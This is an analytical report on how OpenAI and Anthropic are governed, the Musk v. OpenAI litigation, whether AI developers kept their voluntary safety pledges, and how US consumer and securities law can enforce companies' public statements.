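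OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Within OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to intervene against management, relying largely on information from management's own staff. The committee has considerable power if it is willing to use it, but outsiders have little way to tell whether it is, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

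The Charter's promise to assist a rival is less protected than it was in 2019. The restructuring replaced the company whose investors had agreed to put the Charter first, and the promise isn't among the conditions the attorneys general announced. The company's purpose is now the one-sentence mission about benefiting humanity. The foundation's directors could decide that the mission requires them to honour the promise. If they decided that it didn't, the rival could not sue, and an attorney general who challenged the decision would have to argue that dropping the promise meant abandoning the mission.

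### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its original purpose in court. He filed a federal lawsuit in August 2024, after dropping an earlier one in a California state court. At trial, he mainly claimed that OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust created by his donations and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

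The case produced several rulings, but none settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and said it was a toss-up whether a charitable trust existed. In January 2026 she let Musk present his case, rejecting OpenAI's argument that he lacked standing because he had made some gifts through intermediaries.

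The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed for a claim of breach of a charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and, by his account, caused OpenAI to remove the caps on profit. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The judge twice refused to decide whether he had sued in time without a trial, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

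On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Microsoft won on the same ground.

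The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk said the only question was "WHEN they did it" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would first have to overturn the finding on timing, and appeals courts are reluctant to revisit a trial court's view of the facts, such as when a plaintiff knew enough to sue. If he succeeded, he would still have to prove that the trust existed and that OpenAI broke it.

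Neither side can fairly cite the verdict as a judgment on OpenAI's conduct. It does show why a mission that changes in stages is hard to challenge. A donor may have too little evidence of a breach at the first sign of change, but may run out of time to sue while waiting for proof. California's attorney general has clearer standing than a donor and more time, up to ten years, to bring a comparable action, but had already agreed to OpenAI's restructuring.

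### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on, so it never had charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its charter defines its public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) compared the company's certificates of incorporation and found that the 2021 version referred instead to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later phrase is broader, which makes it even harder to check whether the company is meeting it.

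The company supplemented this weak legal duty with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors and remove those it elects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the number it elects was to increase gradually, and it is now four of the seven. One of those four seats needs additional approval. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so trustees who disliked a planned release would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Under Anthropic's safety framework, they must also approve some risk reports.

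By October, the trust had gone about five months without appointing the majority of Anthropic's board that it had the right to elect. That month, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The fourth trust seat had been empty since a resignation in May, and the chief executive could break a tie.

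The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on this committee. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company". The notice gives her a chance to object before an appointment, but not a veto.

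Four of the trust's five seats had occupants when Anthropic filed to go public:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

The trustees are eminent and have no obvious reason to favour quick profits, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders had helped to select the first trustees.

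The stock market listing in November added a second centre of control. The seven co-founders received a single Class F share, which they hold through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. According to Zinner, the final prospectus kept this division of the board.

| Shares | Who holds them | Voting power |
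|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| Class F | The founders' company | 50.1 percent of general votes |
| Class A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of general votes |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

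Anthropic told investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' Class F share, and that they keep its votes even if they give away almost all their other stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

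This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster returns, but some of its shareholders are also suppliers. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company after the offering. Their shares carried no general vote, but suppliers also have contracts that govern rent, financing and deliveries. Zinner pointed out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, although that doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

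### Who can overrule the trust

Under the design Anthropic announced for the trust in 2023, large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe for an untested design. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune still described investors as able to terminate the trust by supermajority. The post by loops found no such power in the certificate of incorporation. The certificate required the trust's consent as well as shareholders' votes to convert the trust's special stock to ordinary shares, so loops inferred that the shareholders' override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

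Anthropic published that agreement with its October filing. Mowshowitz reads the new arrangements as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. That would shift the override from outside investors to people inside the company. The change probably helps the mission if investors are the main threat to it, but helps much less if the trustees want to stop something the founders want to do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the employees sided with him, and many had stock whose value depended on the outcome. Anthropic's employees might act differently, but an arrangement that relies on them to resist their founders is weakest when the founders are popular and the company is doing well.

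The founders could not easily remove the public benefit purpose on their own. Delaware law generally requires the board to propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. With 50.1 percent, the founders could form an ordinary shareholder majority, but they would still need the directors' support and any other votes the charter requires. According to Stokel-Walker, changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties.

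The filing also states that once the founders' special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that even if the trust's stock passed to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. Without the trustees, however, that duty would mean little more than the statute's balancing test.

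Outside shareholders can do little to make the trust follow its own rules. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year before suing to enforce the trust agreement, and keep it throughout the case. That voting power excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. Reuters expected the company to be worth $1.5 trillion, so such a holding would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold. Shareholders can therefore sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance interests, which takes $2 million of stock, far more easily than they can enforce the trust that is meant to make the directors balance those interests well.

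### Does the filing let Anthropic leave its mission?

In the Associated Press story on the filing, experts said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Their point is narrower than the headline about "wiggle room" might suggest, since someone who read only the headline might think the company had reserved the right to drop its mission.

The text of the filing supports the narrower argument. It commits Anthropic to the balancing duty and the stated benefit, and it keeps both in place even if the trust loses control of its stock. The stated wish to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" explains the plans for the special stock coming to an end and does not release Anthropic from the public benefit. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans, so the best evidence of its position is the filing, which describes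 the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That is an argument for trusting the co-founders, but it doesn't answer the point about measurement.

Delaware law also lets a public benefit corporation measure its own progress. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit, but its board sets the objectives and the standards for judging them. Unless its charter requires it, the company doesn't have to publish the report or have it audited by an outsider. Investors can sue under separate rules over false statements in a prospectus, but a vague aim is hard to prove false.

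Anthropic's conduct in autumn 2026 shows that its stated public benefit can cover opposing courses of action. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow the development of frontier AI on its own, and that it considered AI that improves AI essential to its business. On November 30, the company announced a delay to its next pretraining run without waiting for its competitors. "Responsible development" could describe either course, and a court would have no reason to find that either breached the charter. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

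Anthropic's other obligations are much more exact. Zinner reported that the company has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. A long delay to a profitable model would not reduce those bills, and an unpaid supplier could sue for a definite sum. If the board instead released the model early to bring in revenue, shareholders who objected would have to show that no sensible person could have approved the decision.

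## How often have developers kept their public pledges?

Voluntary pledges usually aren't enforceable contracts, so researchers and journalists do most of the checking by comparing each pledge with what the company later published or did. They have not calculated how often developers keep their pledges overall, partly because many pledges are too vague to classify as kept or broken.

A developer *breaches* a pledge by acting against it while it is in force. It *withdraws* a pledge by deleting or replacing the text, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Some pledges are so vague that no outsider can tell whether the developer kept them.

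### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights
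- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each company and indicator, two researchers independently looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

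The companies satisfied an average of 53.3 percent of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 (83.3 percent) and Apple last with four (13.3 percent), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2 percent, but half of them developed no audio or image models and received the points automatically. Palantir, a data analysis company, satisfied 11 indicators, four of them automatically. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment.

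The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) satisfied two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in the body. Only 17 percent fits the company scores, since the other two companies must have satisfied one indicator each.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it received a zero, the same as a company that did nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A careful company might also prefer not to discuss its security. Some companies that received zeros mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

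A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53 percent is therefore the share of indicators for which companies published adequate evidence, and the share they fulfilled could be higher or lower.

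MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year, and all but Inflection replied. Their answers gave more evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research than of information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders or public reporting.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that were easier to check. Each company said it would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Four more companies signed later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Tech Monitor.

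METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories (60 percent) have published the framework they promised. Some of them published late. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six signatories have no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six are in clear breach, because the pledge specified what they had to publish and by when.

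The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the companies more harshly days after the deadline. It found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. Meta had published a framework by then, and xAI a draft, so the group was judging the documents' contents as well as their existence. xAI missed its own May 10 deadline for finishing the draft and published the final version in August.

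Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation SaferAI, examined the twelve documents in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score. A framework scored less for "we may consider" than for "we will".

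The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most developers could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

Eight companies appear in both this evaluation and the White House study.

| Company | White House commitments: indicators with public evidence | Safety framework: score against risk management criteria |
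|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (framework by Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The rankings are similar, but the percentages measure different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks' text, so a low score means a company promised little or made vague promises. A company could score 8 percent and still keep every promise it made. They set a deliberately demanding standard. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. They revised the paper in 2026 to mention version 3 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's score is for version 2.2.

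The most important finding for the Seoul commitments is that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" without saying what would count as severe. The central Seoul promise is to stop when risks exceed a limit, but most of the twelve published frameworks set no measurable limit, so nobody can test whether those companies have kept it.

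Two companies also partly withdrew commitments during the evaluation, weakening their frameworks without a clear explanation. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some emergencies. In the August version, xAI only "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside testing is gone. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The researchers note that the companies' internal practice may not have changed, but without a change log, readers could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

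### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

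*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received close to a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

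OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on social media. They thanked him for his work and said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, but did not address the 20 percent pledge. Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

This looks like a breach, but OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the wording. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, even the New Yorker's figure would have been on schedule. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that other teams' safety research counts towards the total. The promise also gets easier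 to keep over time, because it covers a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has far more now.

Still, a reader in 2023 would hardly have expected OpenAI to leave the team short of chips and then close it within a year. Six anonymous sources said it did, and Leike's public account supports theirs. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI broke the promise as most people understood it. Without the company's own figures, it will be hard to establish whether OpenAI also broke the promise as literally worded.

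None of this affected OpenAI's score in the White House study, in which Wang and colleagues credited the company with advancing AI safety research. They used only information that companies had released themselves, so an unkept promise that the press revealed could not count against the company.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons intended to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles still allowed other work for the armed forces.

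On February 4, 2025, Google replaced both promises with a general commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025). TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) reports that their reason for updating the principles was that the technology had evolved.

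Google's post didn't mention the two promises it had deleted. In a letter to Google, Senator Markey objected to this omission and said the new language was vague. Google explained why it revised its principles in general, but not why more advanced technology made these two promises unsuitable.

This change formally withdrew the pledge. From that day, building a weapon would not breach Google's principles so long as the company considered its oversight appropriate and its conduct consistent with international law. The pledge had lasted nearly seven years, and anyone who relied on it had no notice of the change. But it was specific enough for outsiders to see at once what Google had given up. If Google had used its current wording from 2018, it could have taken on weapons work without deleting anything.

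### Late and missing model cards

A model card, or system card, describes a model's abilities, limits and safety test results. Under the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on all "significant" new public releases. In 2025 three developers faced criticism for releasing models without a model card.

| Model | What happened | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google opened it to the public in March and published a card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental, and the card would come with general availability |
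| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | OpenAI released it in April without a card | It was not a frontier model, so it needed no separate card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | xAI released it in July and published a card in August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not yet published results |

Google and OpenAI both relied on definitions they controlled. Developers decide when a release stops being experimental and which models count as frontier models, and the White House text set no deadline for the reports. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Neither side could prove its case from the Seoul text because it sets no deadline for a company to publish its results.

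The case against xAI is stronger. Stelling and colleagues cite Grok 4 as a case in which xAI failed to follow its own framework, where it had promised to share evaluation results. They add that the model's results on hacking tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI could defend itself by pointing out that the draft applied only to future models not yet in development, but it never had to make that argument because nobody could require it to answer.

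### Which pledges developers tend to keep

The individual indicators in the White House study suggest that companies more often kept pledges that were easy or useful to them. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, because each had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only they had red-teamed for every risk the commitment listed. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats.

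A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some of these commitments than for others. A company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. But a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws works only if outsiders know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, and for most of them the most likely explanation is that they had no such scheme for AI systems.

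Developers have been most reliable at keeping pledges to produce a document or join a group, and least reliable when a pledge required them to give up something valuable, such as chips, a line of business or control over information. But Anthropic spent money and computing power to keep its promise to build classifiers against biological weapons, while Mistral AI and five others never published a promised framework, which would have taken them little effort. The best-known broken promises are also a poor sample of pledges overall, because journalists investigate a pledge when someone complains about it.

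A company that keeps a pledge might have done the same thing without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored better because their business practices already matched the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the rest, but they include some of the world's largest companies, which have the most staff to write reports. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what the company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did to meet it.

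### The Paris Call of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, governments and AI companies signed a new declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration is open to further signatures. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The copies also differ in substance, because the Dutch one and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian one does not.

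*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA called it weak.

The promises vary a good deal in strength.

| Subject | Wording | What an outsider could check |
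|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers "commit to disclose" them | Whether a disclosure exists, but not whether it is complete |
| Independent evaluation | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little, since no one is named to judge what is appropriate |
| Means of shutting models down | Developers commit to having them for operations "within their control" | Little without access to the company's systems |
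| Results of evaluations | Signatories agree to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | Whether they publish, once a format exists |
| Serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information | Nothing, because this is an opinion |

The clause on independent evaluation also qualifies developers' support, which must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that changed nothing could claim to have complied. The commitment to shutdown mechanisms is firmer and expressly covers training and internal use as well as released products.

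None of the promises in the Paris declaration has a deadline, so a signatory that publishes nothing is never late. The Seoul commitments did have a deadline, which is why outsiders could say in February 2025 which signatories had missed it. Mistral AI was one of them, and it has now signed the Paris declaration, which credits the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation.

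## When does the law enforce a public statement that is not a contract?

The Seoul commitments were not a contract, so nobody could sue Mistral AI under them for failing to publish a framework. But a company can be liable for a public statement if the statement misleads customers or investors, or if someone reasonably relies on a promise in it. A person the company has injured may also use its statements as evidence that it was careless. American law has separate rules for each of these situations.

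| Legal route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | An order to stop, and refunds in some cases |
| State consumer law | The attorney general and, in most states, consumers | Much the same, though states differ | Penalties, refunds and court orders |
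| Securities law, for a share offering | Investors who bought the shares on offer | An important statement was false or misleading | Compensation for the fall in the shares' value |
| Securities law, for other statements | Investors and the securities regulator | The same, and (for investors) that the company knew or was reckless | Compensation or penalties |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on a promise | The promise was clear and relying on it was reasonable | Enforcement, or compensation for the cost of relying on it |
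| Negligence | Someone the company harmed | The company failed to take reasonable care | Damages |

### Deceptive statements to consumers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

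A false statement about what a company does is the easiest kind to challenge, because an investigator can compare it with the company's records. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for years while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. The case depended on how the software worked, and Zoom settled.

A statement like "We plan to do X" is harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to prove that the plan didn't exist when the company announced it. Courts accept that someone can lie about an intention. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English court held a company's directors liable for telling the public they were borrowing to improve its buildings and expand its trade, when they actually wanted the money for urgent debts. American courts follow the same rule, but the proof is usually in private messages that outsiders can't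 see before they sue.

The FTC often treats a broken promise as deceptive even if the company meant it at first, because customers keep relying on the promise while it stands. Everalbum, a photo storage company, told users that it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them indefinitely. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. An AI developer could lose far more from an order like that than from a fine.

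Materiality makes it harder to use Section 5 against a broken safety pledge. OpenAI's promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to superalignment probably mattered to researchers choosing an employer, but few people would have picked a chatbot because of it. By contrast, parents may well choose a chatbot because its developer says it is safe for teenagers.

Vague wording also protects a company. A boast too general for anyone to rely on is called *puffery*, and courts don't treat it as deceptive. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes Anthropic's answer to a researcher who had resigned and accused it of acting irresponsibly. "Strongest" implies a comparison, but a court would first have to decide what to compare. Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and an investigator could check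 whether it ran them. On its *Transparency Hub* in July, Anthropic (2026) described how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that combines fact and aspiration. If a critic found one commitment unfulfilled, the company could reply that it was still working towards it.

The FTC's remedies are weak for a first offence. It usually can't fine a company for breaking Section 5 once, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of winning refunds in court. Most companies settle and accept an order that often lasts 20 years. Breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC said it had violated the order from its 2011 case.

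### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before the confirmation. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. With both the marketing and the internal safety records, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

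In the latest step on public record, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency didn't name them. The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, so they are not accusations. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agency named no specific conduct when it confirmed the investigation.

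Only the FTC can bring a case under Section 5, so its choice of targets matters. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic has been in a public dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. In August a federal court found that the government had retaliated against the company in the military dispute, although an appeals court upheld one of the government's measures in September. Neither ruling concerned the FTC, but the agency could still decide for political reasons whether to bring a sound case.

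### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further and sued. Every state has a consumer protection law similar to Section 5, and many of these laws allow penalties for a first offence. Most also let consumers sue, though often only if they have suffered a loss.

These laws can cover a company's statements about its conduct as well as advertisements for its products. In 1998 Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike in California over letters and press releases defending the treatment of workers at its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the US constitution protected the statements as part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court held in 2002 that they were commercial speech, because a seller had made them about its own business to an audience that included its customers. Nike settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were false. A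 developer's blog post about its safety testing could fall under the same reasoning, while an essay on whether AI threatens humanity probably would not. In 2004 California's voters barred private suits by people who, like Kasky, had not lost any money themselves.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit has ten counts, including negligence and deceptive practices. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. The total could be very large if a court counts a separate violation for each user.

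The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes many of OpenAI's public statements, and some would be much easier to prove false than others.

| Statement Florida quotes | What Florida would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| Parental controls are "built with safety in mind" | Parents would read this as a claim about results, and the results were poor |
| On some data science tasks, ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" | OpenAI's tests don't support the comparison |
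| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Reasonable users would take this more or less literally |
| OpenAI would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | This was untrue in 2015, or OpenAI kept using it to attract customers after it became untrue |

The claim about data science is the most exact and so the easiest to test, but it has little to do with the deaths and violence at the centre of the case. The parental controls matter more, but Florida has to dispute the slogan "built with safety in mind". It replies "Not so", although a product can be unsafe even if its designers thought about safety.

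On the 2015 promise, Florida quotes an executive's private notes from 2017, which include "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". The notes are evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were considering two years after the promise, but they don't show that it was insincere in 2015.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements about using ChatGPT to run a farm or manage one's health didn't mention that it can be wrong. OpenAI can point to the warning about mistakes that appears in ChatGPT, but a warning that customers see only later may not correct an advertisement that has already misled them. As evidence of unreliability, Florida cites a study that found errors in about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about the news, though that figure covers several companies' chatbots, not just ChatGPT.

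Florida asked for a temporary injunction on September 28. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as still under deliberation.

On October 14 eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). "Adequate" is partly a matter of opinion, but the states could argue that it implies facts, for example that OpenAI finished its tests before a release and fixed the problems it found.

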